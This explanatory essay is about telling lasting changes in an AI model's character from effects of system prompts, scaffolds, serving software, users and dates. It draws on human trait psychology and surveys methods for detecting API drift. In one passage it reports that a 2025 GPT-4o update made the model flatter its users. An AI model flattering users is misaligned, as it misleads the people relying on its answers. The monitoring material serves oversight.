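# Telling lasting changes in an AI model's character from effects of platform, context and time

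## What can change when a model seems to change

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train one on a very large amount of writing, train it further to act as an assistant, and then offer it through chat apps, coding tools and other companies' products. People who work with the same assistant every day get used to how much it explains, how readily it agrees and what it refuses to do. Sometimes this behavior seems to change. New training can cause this by changing the model itself. The cause can also lie outside the model, in the product around it, the wording of a task, the length of a conversation or even the date.

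Suppose users complain for three weeks that an assistant has become curt. It used to write several friendly paragraphs and now writes two sentences. Some people see the change only in the coding tool, some only late in long conversations, and many notice nothing. The developer has announced no new version.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began reporting worse responses from its Claude models in early August 2025. Staff at first found the reports hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic investigated and found three separate infrastructure bugs.

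### The layers of a deployed model

The innermost layer is the weights, the numbers learned in training that define a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how developers set them. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large corpus. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again, using example conversations and human ratings of answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner and values. Lin stresses that post-training does not add a removable filter to a neutral core, because the same weights also encode the model's knowledge and skills.

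Conversations do not change a model's weights after training, so a model cannot pick up lasting curtness from its users unless the developer trains it again, perhaps on logs of those conversations. But the same model name does not guarantee the same weights, because a service can put new weights behind an old name or send some messages in a conversation to a different model.

A model's weights produce a probability distribution for each next token, and a sampling rule picks a token from it. The same question can therefore get a long answer and then a short one when nothing has changed, so one curt reply is weak evidence of any change.

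Serving software, which runs the model's arithmetic on the provider's machines, has small effects of its own. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the same multiple-choice questions while varying the number of requests processed together, the numerical precision or the type of graphics chip. For each, the standard deviation of accuracy was about half a percent of the mean. Faults can have much larger effects. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer and blogger Willison relayed Anthropic's notice that an upgrade of its serving software had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers over 56.5 hours.

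Many services also run filters, separate programs that block or overwrite text. According to Lin, the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, uses server-side filters that interrupt answers on politically sensitive topics, and the weights also contain trained refusals.

The reasoning setting can also change. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this setting controls how much they write. The product's developer usually chooses the default, and most people leave it alone.

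The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, often unseen by the user. It covers the assistant's identity, tools, output format and rules for refusing. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed, from 62 vendors. Anthropic was the only vendor in the collection with a dated official archive. Across 12 published prompts for its Sonnet models, each revision added or removed 1,319 words on average. The published text is probably only part of what the model receives. In five matched pairs, the official prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked versions 20,215, with most of the extra text about tools. Nobody outside the company can fully verify the leaked copies.

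Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for brevity and language asking for thoroughness together in 286 of the 407 files. A small edit to such a file might make a model's replies curter, although they studied only the texts, not how models behave under them.

The scaffold is a program around the model and its prompt that splits up tasks, supplies tools and passes text back to the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospital tools that use the same weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A doctor would find the first tool quick and the second cautious. The paper writes this as B = f(M, S, C),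 where B is behaviour, M is the weights, S is everything wrapped around them (including the prompt, memory and interface) and C is the context of use, such as the users, tasks and oversight. Someone who tests M alone cannot predict B, and someone who sees B change cannot tell from that alone whether M, S or C changed.

Lin distinguishes three things that the word "memory" can refer to. The first is information in the model's weights. The second is the current input, which includes the conversation so far and lasts only while it fits into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. The third is information stored outside the model, such as user profiles and saved notes, which the product can copy into later conversations. A saved note can therefore affect a conversation that looks new.

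Finally, the users and their tasks can change. If many new users arrive with quick factual questions, the average answer gets shorter, even though each question would have received the same answer a month earlier. The way people work with a model can also affect the results. Lin cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later trial used the same cases but had doctor and model assess each case separately before the model combined the two views. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the workflow, since the model had not changed.

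Who can check a layer depends on who runs it. The host is the product or service through which people reach a model, including its servers, settings, system prompt and tools. The model's developer may run the host, or another company may.

| Layer | How it could make replies curt | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New post-training rewarded short answers | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
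| Sampling and serving software | A faulty upgrade cuts answers off early | Whoever runs the servers |
| Reasoning settings | The default drops from high to medium | The host; users, if the product shows the setting |
| System prompt | A new line asks for brevity | The host; outsiders only through publication or leaks |
| Scaffold | The tool shows only a summary of each answer | The host; anyone, if the code is public |
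| Memory | A saved note reads "prefers brief answers" | The host; the user, if the product displays its notes |
| Conversation history | The host drops older messages | The host; the user sees the transcript but not the cuts |
| Users and tasks | More people ask quick questions | The host, from its logs |

An outside researcher can get around some of this by sending text directly to an endpoint, a network address at which a provider serves a named model. This removes the chat app's system prompt, scaffold and memory, but not what the provider adds on its own servers. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 empty, the model still had the current date because the provider had inserted it where users could not see it. Lin concludes that, for models with closed weights, outsiders cannot see where trained behaviour ends and external filtering begins.

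### What "character" means, and what has it

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, such as answering factual questions in under fifty words unless the user asks for more. Being curt with a user once is a single event, not a disposition. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. This definition doesn't assume feelings or a human-like mind, so even an AI that rigidly follows fixed rules has a character in this sense.

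Forethought, a research organisation, uses "AI character" broadly, to mean the character of the weights together with any scaffolding, system prompt and output filters. It may also mean the character of several AIs that work as one. On that usage, an operator who adds "be brief" to a system prompt has changed the AI's character, though an engineer who uses "model" to mean the weights would say that the model hasn't changed. Both are right, because they are describing different things. People make mistakes when they establish a claim about the weights and then repeat it about the whole system, or the reverse.

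"The system" may mean the weights, the assistant character that users recognise, or the model with its scaffold and memory. Philosophers disagree about which of these a user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On this view, the same entity can continue when a service switches models mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour tying the entity to one model running in one conversation, so a switch brings in a new entity.

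A user who wants to know whether the assistant has changed doesn't need to settle that dispute. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, points out that people recognise a character before they have any view about what bears it, and that the character and its bearer can each change without the other. A different model can closely reproduce the old manner, which can also disappear during a single conversation.

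Loi also separates surface markers, such as favourite phrases, from a broader pattern of tendencies that would also appear in unfamiliar tasks and could be used to predict behaviour in them. A lower word count is a surface marker. It would suggest a change of character if the assistant had also begun, for example, to ignore users' worries and answer only the literal question across many kinds of request. Loi lists several other explanations for what users think they recognise, including system prompts, differences between tasks and selective exposure to striking examples. Loi's argument is conditional throughout, and Loi reports no experiment that rules out these explanations.

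### Location, breadth and persistence

People who ask whether a change is "durable" are usually asking at once where it is stored, how broadly it shows and how long it lasts, though these can vary separately.

How long a change in behavior lasts is a poor guide to whether it comes from the model's weights or its context. Suppose a company puts "answer in two sentences" in the system prompt of its help-desk assistant and leaves it there for a year. Customers get curt answers all year, but the weights haven't changed, and the same model is as talkative as before in other products.

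Suppose a developer rewards terse comments while training a model to review computer code, and the new model is terse in code review and nowhere else. The change is in the weights and will last, but a test made of ordinary chat would miss it. A tendency that is in the weights but appears only when certain cues are present is a conditional disposition. *Augur* (2026), a study of a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports a real example. A specially trained model scored 73% with the product's own prompt and 0% with a generic one. Training had tied the model's output format to the product's prompt, and under the generic prompt it proposed actions outside the five permitted answers, so the 0% doesn't measure its judgement.

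How widely a change appears can also be a misleading sign of how long it will last. A server fault might cut short every answer in every product for two days, then disappear once it is repaired. A saved note that one user prefers short answers may last for months, even though it affects only that user's account.

In the hardest mismatch, a service changes only briefly, but the disposition behind the change lasts in the weights. Suppose a developer releases new weights on Friday that make every reply curt, then restores the old ones on Monday. Users get curt replies for three days, but anyone who kept a copy of Friday's weights could still reproduce the curtness a year later.

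Strictly defined, a durable change is a change in disposition that the weights carry and that persists across dates until further training. It may show in many contexts or only a few. The code reviewer's terseness is a durable change and the help-desk assistant's is not, although the distinction may not matter to the help desk's customers.

### What turns on the answer

The right fix depends on which layer changed. If post-training made the model curt, the developer can retrain it or go back to earlier weights. Retraining takes the most work and could damage the model's skills, which depend on the same weights. If a line in a system prompt caused the change, the host can delete it the same day. The host could also use a prompt to mask a trained habit, but the habit would remain in every product without that prompt. If the cause is a server fault, an engineer needs to fix the server. Retraining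 the model to compensate would leave it too wordy once the fault was fixed.

Sometimes more than one layer needs fixing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces one wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding tool, to a lower reasoning default, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt asking for brevity. Anthropic reversed or repaired each one separately. OpenAI also worked on more than one layer after an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter its users. An OpenAI employee quoted by Willison (2025) described the first fix as a change to the system message. OpenAI began withdrawing the update itself on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both training and system prompts among the further steps. Training can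 also spread a habit further than intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit of using goblin metaphors partly to training for one optional personality.

The cause of a change also matters to users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some people grieved when an AI companion's personality changed. If a prompt caused the change, the host may be able to restore the familiar manner within hours, but if the developer has retired the old weights, a prompt may produce only an imitation of it.

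A developer is right to do nothing when the mix of questions has shifted, or when chance and closer attention from users explain the reports. Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. Retraining the model in response to unfounded complaints would introduce a real change.

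## How a disposition is separated from its situation

A developer investigating complaints about a curt assistant has to work out how much of the curtness comes from the model and how much from its surroundings. Psychologists have faced the same problem with people for about a century, and their debate produced a way of separating these influences on a score. The method also works for models, with some changes.

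### The argument about human traits

Early personality researchers assumed that traits show directly in behaviour, so a conscientious child would be more conscientious than other children in class, at home and at play. To test this, they scored people's behaviour in two situations and calculated the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one doesn't help predict the other. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb collected daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14.

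Mischel had reviewed decades of such results in a 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, and concluded that researchers were looking for consistency in the wrong places. A boy who talked a lot at meals, for example, might be quiet on a hike. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality, and a long dispute followed over whether the person or the situation mattered more.

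Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person's character. Mood, company and luck affect what a person does on one occasion, but over many occasions these influences largely cancel out. The older Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging can help. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, averages over two separate sets of k situations should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 and 21 situations in each set, the predicted correlation is 0.77. Newcomb's low figure is therefore compatible with quite stable differences in how outgoing the boys were overall.

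In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) examined 3,512 occasions from the lives of 42 people. Single responses were seldom consistent, but averages were stable over time and consistent across situations. Both sides of the person–situation dispute were partly right. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a study of everyday life, found that differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variation in traits such as how outgoing or agreeable they were at a given moment, and the rest was variation within the same person.

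Averaging a person's behavior across situations discards information about how it varies between them. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, illustrate this by comparing climate with weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who kept only the averages could not forecast tomorrow's weather or study what drives it. Mischel and Shoda proposed that much of a person's variation across situations is itself stable. For example, two people may be equally aggressive on average, yet one bullies subordinates and is charming to superiors, while the other does the reverse.

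Their evidence came from another summer camp, this time for children aged 7 to 13, many of whom had behaviour problems. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child reacted to five situations: teasing or threats from another child, a friendly approach from another child, and a warning, a punishment or praise from an adult. The researchers then compared each child's reactions with the camp's average for the same situation, to remove effects shared by most children, such as being more aggressive when teased.

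The ups and downs left in each child's profile were partly repeated in a second set of observations. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. If children differed only in their overall level of each behavior, these ups and downs would be noise and the correlations would average zero. One child was unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a child approached in a friendly way. Mischel and Shoda call these "if-then" profiles: *if* an adult warns him, *then* he lashes out. The correlations are moderate at best, and a camp for troubled children may not be typical, but the correlations are hard to explain as noise.

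People may judge consistency by the stability of such profiles. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students, some of whom considered themselves consistently conscientious. Those students behaved no more uniformly across situations than the others, but their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for students who considered themselves inconsistent. Users who feel that an assistant is "always like this" may likewise be recognising a stable pattern of variation across situations rather than uniform behaviour.

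### Trait, occasion and error

Latent state-trait theory, which Steyer and colleagues developed, builds the situation into the measurement. Its starting point is that nobody ever measures a trait in a situational vacuum. In the notation of *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, a score Y splits into three parts:

Y = ξ + ζ + ε

Here the trait, ξ, is the score expected from this person at this time, averaged over situations. The state residual, ζ, is how much the particular situation raises or lowers that expected score. Measurement error, ε, is everything else. To separate the three, researchers take several measures on each of several occasions. They attribute what persists across occasions to the trait, what the measures share on only one occasion to the state residual, and the rest to error.

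Researchers then report each part as a share of the total variance. Suppose anxiety scores in a group have a variance of 100, of which the trait contributes 60, the occasion 25 and error 15. The consistency coefficient is 0.60 and the occasion-specificity coefficient is 0.25. Reliability is their sum, 0.85. Because reliability includes the occasion's share, a highly reliable test can still mostly measure how people feel on the day they take it.

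Latent state-trait theory allows traits to change. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait for a "person-at-time-t", so the same person may have a different trait value next year. In an AI model, a lasting change in character would be a change in this trait value.

The state residual is harder to interpret. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out that if researchers have not recorded the situations, this term mixes the effect a situation has on everybody with its particular effect on one person. A developer who logs only dates and scores has the same problem. Poor scores on one day could come from a server fault that shortened every model's answers, or from one model's unusual response to a new prompt.

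### The same sum for a model

With a model, a tester can record far more of the situation and give each part its own term:

score = overall mean + version + host + context + occasion + interactions + noise

"Version" here means a specific set of weights, whatever name the service gives it. The host effect is how much a product raises or lowers the score for all versions. The context effect is the same measure for a task or prompt, and the occasion effect is the same measure for a date. Noise includes the randomness in how the model picks each token. An interaction is the part of one factor's effect that depends on another factor. For example, there is a version-by-host interaction if switching from the old weights to the new ones increases a model's curtness more in a coding tool than in a chat app.

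Suppose a tester runs the old and new weights on the same host, in the same context and on the same day. The effects of host, context and occasion cancel when the tester subtracts one score from the other, leaving the version effect, its interactions and noise. If the tester instead compares June's scores with July's, the difference also includes the occasion effect. It includes the host effect too if the host edited its system prompt in between, because a host with new settings counts as a different host.

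A general change is the average difference between the two sets of weights across hosts and contexts, called the version effect. A local change is the amount by which the difference on one host or in one context departs from that average, called a version-by-host or version-by-context interaction. Mischel similarly distinguishes the elevation of a person's profile, which is their average level of a behavior across situations, from its shape, which is how the behavior varies between situations.

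A change limited to one context can still last, as with the model trained to be terse in code review. If a change lasts, the difference between versions should vary little from one occasion to another (a small version-by-occasion interaction), unless the date itself cues the behavior.

Mischel and Shoda defined contexts by events such as teasing, which can happen anywhere, rather than places such as the dining hall, because a profile tied to places would be of little use outside the camp they studied. "The coding tool" is a place in this sense. Finding that a model is curt there is less informative than finding that it is curt whenever a prompt contains a long list of tools, because testers can use the second finding to predict the model's behavior in a product nobody has tested yet.

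### Two changes with the same average

In an invented example, a model ignores a user's stated worry in 10% of answers on each of three hosts. After an update, the tester measures again and gets one of two results.

| Host | Before | After, case A | Rise minus average rise | After, case B | Rise minus average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 10% | 30% | +12.3 points | 18% | +0.3 points |
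| Coding tool | 10% | 12% | −5.7 points | 17% | −0.7 points |
| Help desk | 10% | 11% | −6.7 points | 18% | +0.3 points |
| Average | 10% | 17.7% | | 17.7% | |

The average rise is 7.7 points in both cases. In case B, every host's rise is close to that average, and leaving out any one host would give an average between 7.5 and 8 points. In case A, no host's rise is close to the average, which would fall to 1.5 points without the chat app.

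If each percentage comes from 200 answers, chance alone would often produce a rise of 1 or 2 points but almost never one of 20. So case A is a large change in the chat app, with little sign of change elsewhere, and only case B looks like a general change. Three hosts is still a very small sample, and a separate measure, the generalisability coefficient, is needed to estimate how well a profile would generalise to new test conditions.

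An average can also hide a change completely. If the figures after the update were 20%, 5% and 5%, the average would still be 10%. A developer who watched only the average would see no change, even while users of the chat app complained.

The table doesn't show what caused either pattern. In case A, the new weights may respond to something in the chat app's prompt, or the chat app may have changed its prompt on the day of the update. To find out, the tester can run the old weights in the current chat app. If the old weights also ignore the worry 30% of the time, the change to the app is enough to explain the rise. If they stay near 10%, the new weights are reacting to something in the app.

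Case B needs the same check. All three hosts may call the same endpoint, so a fault on the provider's servers or a hidden instruction could raise all three scores even if the model had not been retrained.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the unit of measurement. All three hosts here started at 10%, which keeps the comparison simple. Suppose a behaviour rises from 10% to 20% on one host and from 40% to 60% on another. The rises are 10 and 20 percentage points, which suggests an interaction. But the odds (the chance that the behaviour occurs divided by the chance that it does not) increase by a factor of 2.25 on both hosts, so there is no interaction on that scale. A tester should choose the scale before looking at the results and be wary of an interaction that appears on only one scale.

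### Why one scaffold cannot isolate the model

Testing every model in the same simple scaffold may help separate disposition from situation, since nothing around the model varies. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, does this with the Model Temperament Index, a set of tests for how AI models tend to behave. Its four scales measure how much a model's answers vary with circumstances, how readily it goes along with instructions and opinions, how much attention it gives to relationships, and how well it copes with stress. Jeong scored ten small models with public weights over about 1,930 runs in total.

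Jeong divides an AI agent into a "core", the architecture and weights, and a "shell", which includes the system prompt, tools, conversation history and randomness setting. In Jeong's tests, each model ran with its default system prompt and randomness set to zero. Jeong argues that this minimal shell lets the tests isolate the core's tendencies.

Testing a model in a minimal shell does not isolate its core, because even a minimal shell can affect the model's behavior. Comparing two models in the same shell cancels the shell's general effect, but not its interaction with each model's core. Repeating the test in that shell would measure the mixture of core and shell effects more precisely without separating them.

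In Jeong's tests, Llama 3.1 changed its stated opinion in 50% of scenarios when a user repeatedly objected, and Mistral 7B did so in 70%, so Mistral seems more yielding by nature. Suppose that with a help-desk prompt the figures were 60% and 40%, respectively. Averaged over both shells, each model would yield 55% of the time, and the apparent difference between the cores would disappear. The help-desk figures are invented, but a test with only one shell can't rule them out.

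The index gives some reason to expect such interactions. Its first scale measures how much a model's answers vary when the wording or setting changes but the task does not. Scores for the nine models trained to follow instructions ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. Models that differ this much in sensitivity to context probably also differ in how they respond to a new shell.

The shell also differed somewhat between models. Default system prompts can vary by model, and the version of Llama 3.1 without assistant training needed a different prompt format because it has no chat interface. Jeong treats the two Llama versions as different cores in identical shells, and reports that assistant training cut sensitivity to circumstances from 0.56 to 0.16. The training may well explain most of that drop, but some of it could come from the prompt format.

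Jeong largely concedes the point in a list of limitations, which includes the use of a single shell. Jeong leaves open how much another shell would change a profile and proposes a study that crosses several cores with several shells. Jeong's earlier *Model Medicine* (2026) also describes the index as a tool for profiling, not diagnosis. On this reading, each profile describes a core with one scaffold. A company that uses that same scaffold could run the tests before and after an update and learn something useful about its own product, but it could not assume that the result holds for anyone else's.

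### Does human trait theory apply to models at all?

There are good reasons to doubt the results when language models take human personality questionnaires. These questionnaires rely on self-report, and Jeong argues that language models lack the insight into themselves that this requires. Jeong cites results from the TRAIT benchmark, in which models' descriptions of their own traits often disagreed with the decisions they made. A questionnaire's layout may also lead a model to favour certain answers, and some items are about emotions that a model may not have.

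Words for human traits may not fit models. Psychologists identified broad traits such as agreeableness by studying which behaviours go together in people, and the same behaviours may not go together in models. In Jeong's tests of nine models, obeying a formatting rule and giving way to a user's opinion had a correlation of 0.002, so calling a model "compliant" would combine two apparently unrelated tendencies. This is weak evidence, because with nine models even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant, and most of the models followed the formatting rules about equally well.

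What counts as an individual is also less clear for a model than for a person. A person is in one situation at a time and carries memories from it into the next, whereas the same model weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, under system prompts that assign different characters. Jeong prefers the word "temperament" to "personality", partly because a model's tendencies are set in training and do not develop over a lifetime.

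The best evidence on the other side comes from a model's internal activity. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) studied one open model with 8 billion weights. For each of the Big Five, the five broad traits most common in personality research, they had a language model write 500 pairs of opposite reactions, with both reactions in a pair set in the same situation. They then searched the open model's internal activity for features that were active far more often for one kind of reaction. The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the opposite ones. After they reworded the text, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature's activity did not depend only on particular words.

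When Zhang and colleagues strengthened or weakened such features, the model's advice shifted towards or away from the trait across a separate and varied set of situations. This roughly fits trait theory, which predicts that a single internal cause will have related effects in many situations. But the experiment used one small model, and the researchers produced the shifts by intervening in it, so it does not establish that ordinary differences between two versions of a model fall along the same five traits. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work in which giving a model a persona changed how it described itself much more than how it behaved.

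The sum of effects does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. In latent state-trait theory, a trait is just an expected score, and anything that can be measured repeatedly under varied conditions has one. Models suit the method better than people do in one respect. Newcomb could not repeat the boys' summer, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the same conversation a thousand times without one run affecting the next.

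The Big Five and Jeong's four scales both need separate evidence for each kind of model. Until that evidence exists, it is safer for a tester to describe the behaviour plainly. For example, others can check the claim that "the new version ignores users' worries more often on all three hosts, by about 8 points", and this claim leaves open whether the model has become disagreeable.

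## Monitoring a model's outputs over time and across hosts

For the comparisons described so far, the tester must know which weights produced each answer, and outsiders rarely know this about a commercial model. If an assistant turns curt in July, they can only send text to an endpoint and compare the answers with ones they saved in June or with answers from another host of the same model.

A difference between one answer from each of two months is weak evidence that a model has changed, because sampling makes answers vary anyway. People monitoring the model have to ask the same questions many times in each month and work out whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

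### How a two-sample test works

Suppose a tester asks an assistant the same question ten times in June and ten times in July, and the average answer falls from 120 words to 90. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The tester pools the twenty answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, measures the gap between the groups' average lengths, and repeats this 1,000 times. If only 8 of the 1,000 splits give a gap of 30 words or more, the p-value is 0.008, which means a gap this large would be rare if nothing had changed.

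The tester chooses a threshold in advance, such as 0.05, and treats any lower p-value as an alarm. With that threshold, about 5% of tests on an unchanged model will raise a false alarm. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. Power grows with the size of the change and the number of answers, and it falls if the tester lowers the threshold to reduce false alarms.

Length is a crude measure, since two models can write equally long answers that have little else in common. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. They scored the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculated a distance between the two sets of answers:

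D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the first set, y and y′ are answers from the second, and E means the average over all such pairs. If both sets come from the same source, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero.

To measure the test's power, or how often it detects a real change, Gao and colleagues altered open models in known ways. They either stored the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which hosts do to save money, or added a hidden statistical watermark to the text. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so a single test would miss a typical change of this kind nearly a quarter of the time.

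Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone who measures drift should check the test the way a laboratory checks a scale. The first check is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Next, the tester makes changes of known strength to see how small a change the test can detect. A tester who then finds no drift should report how large a change the test could have missed. None of the several studies of drift in deployed models that Kaplan reviewed reported the smallest change it could have detected.

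### Log-probability tracking

Text output leaves out much of what the model computes. Some endpoints also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These log-probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because other people's requests share the same hardware, but their averages are steady.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to monitor commercial endpoints in four steps:

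1. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20 of them, depending on the provider).
2. They averaged each token's log-probability over the latest 24 samples and over the 24 before those, so that each comparison set roughly one day against the previous day.
3. They took the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and averaged these differences over all the tokens to get one number.
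4. They recorded a suspected change when this number was above 1.0 and also at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average for that endpoint.

The alarm rule is very strict because the monitoring added up to 42.8 years of endpoint time, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised nearly 4,000 alarms even if no provider had changed anything. The strict rule also misses small changes, since a value of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The true number of changes was therefore probably higher than the number recorded.

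Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints at 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Models with public weights accounted for 34 of the changes. That majority is expected, since most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or about one per endpoint every four years, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers, which host open models, had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, or slightly more than one per endpoint each year.

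Publishing the weights therefore didn't make the service more stable. Anyone can download and keep them, but a host can still change the precision, the software or the model itself.

Nobody outside the providers knows what caused the 37 alarms. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm was probably trivial. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

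In laboratory tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. It has trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the model. It also checks only the first token of an answer. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them, which might not change the first token at all. The method could therefore miss that an assistant had become curt.

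### Methods that need only text

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Two methods from early 2026 need only the output text.

The first relies on prompts for which a model's two likeliest next tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature (the setting for randomness) of zero, a model should always output its likeliest next token. But tiny numerical differences between runs can change which of the two ranks first, so the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the endpoint returns only one of them.

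Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found such prompts by sending very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They then recorded 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and compared later answers with these.

In the simplest version of the test, the tester raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not the other. If k tokens are exactly tied, and the samples contain n₁ and n₂ answers, the chance of a false alarm is at most

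k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂.

With a two-way tie, 50 reference answers and 3 new ones, the false alarm rate is 25%, because three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time. Ten new answers would reduce it to 0.2%. The test is much less likely to miss a change that breaks the tie. That happens only if all 50 reference answers were the surviving token, which has a probability of 1 in 2^50.

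To keep costs low, Chauvin and colleagues collected only three new answers per prompt but averaged the differences over five prompts. For live services, they also checked whether a difference lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One has a documented cause. According to its public changelog, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January.

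The second method is to send every endpoint the same fixed questions. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor, which collects 800 short answers each time it checks an endpoint. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents the text and measures the distance between the new lists and an earlier baseline. It adds up the evidence across checks, so a small difference that keeps recurring eventually triggers an alarm.

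Leshin and colleagues tried this on a model they ran themselves. The system detected switches to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and lower-precision weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

Both text methods compare new answers with a fixed baseline, so they can detect gradual drift that a comparison of neighbouring days can miss. If a model drifts a little each day for a month, the difference between any two neighbouring days may be too small to raise an alarm, but the last day's answers may be far from the baseline.

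| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity in controlled tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year | Detects one step of fine-tuning |
| Near-tied prompts | Text, and prompts that produce a tie (found on 78% of 131 endpoints) | $2.20 a year | Detects one step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably |
| Fixed prompts | Text | 800 short requests per check | Detects most changes at once, a small temperature change after 18 checks |
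| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference sample | $146 a year | Detects 42 steps of fine-tuning more than half the time |

The dollar figures are for hourly checks of one endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The sensitivity figures come from different experiments, so they give only a rough ranking.

### Comparing hosts at the same moment

An outsider can also send the same prompts to several hosts on the same day. This shows whether a model offered under one name behaves the same on each host, and it rules out the date as an explanation for any differences.

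Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They ran the weights themselves to get reference answers and compared these with answers from 31 endpoints at nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both the full-precision weights and a common half-precision version, so that ordinary rounding would not cause a failure. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

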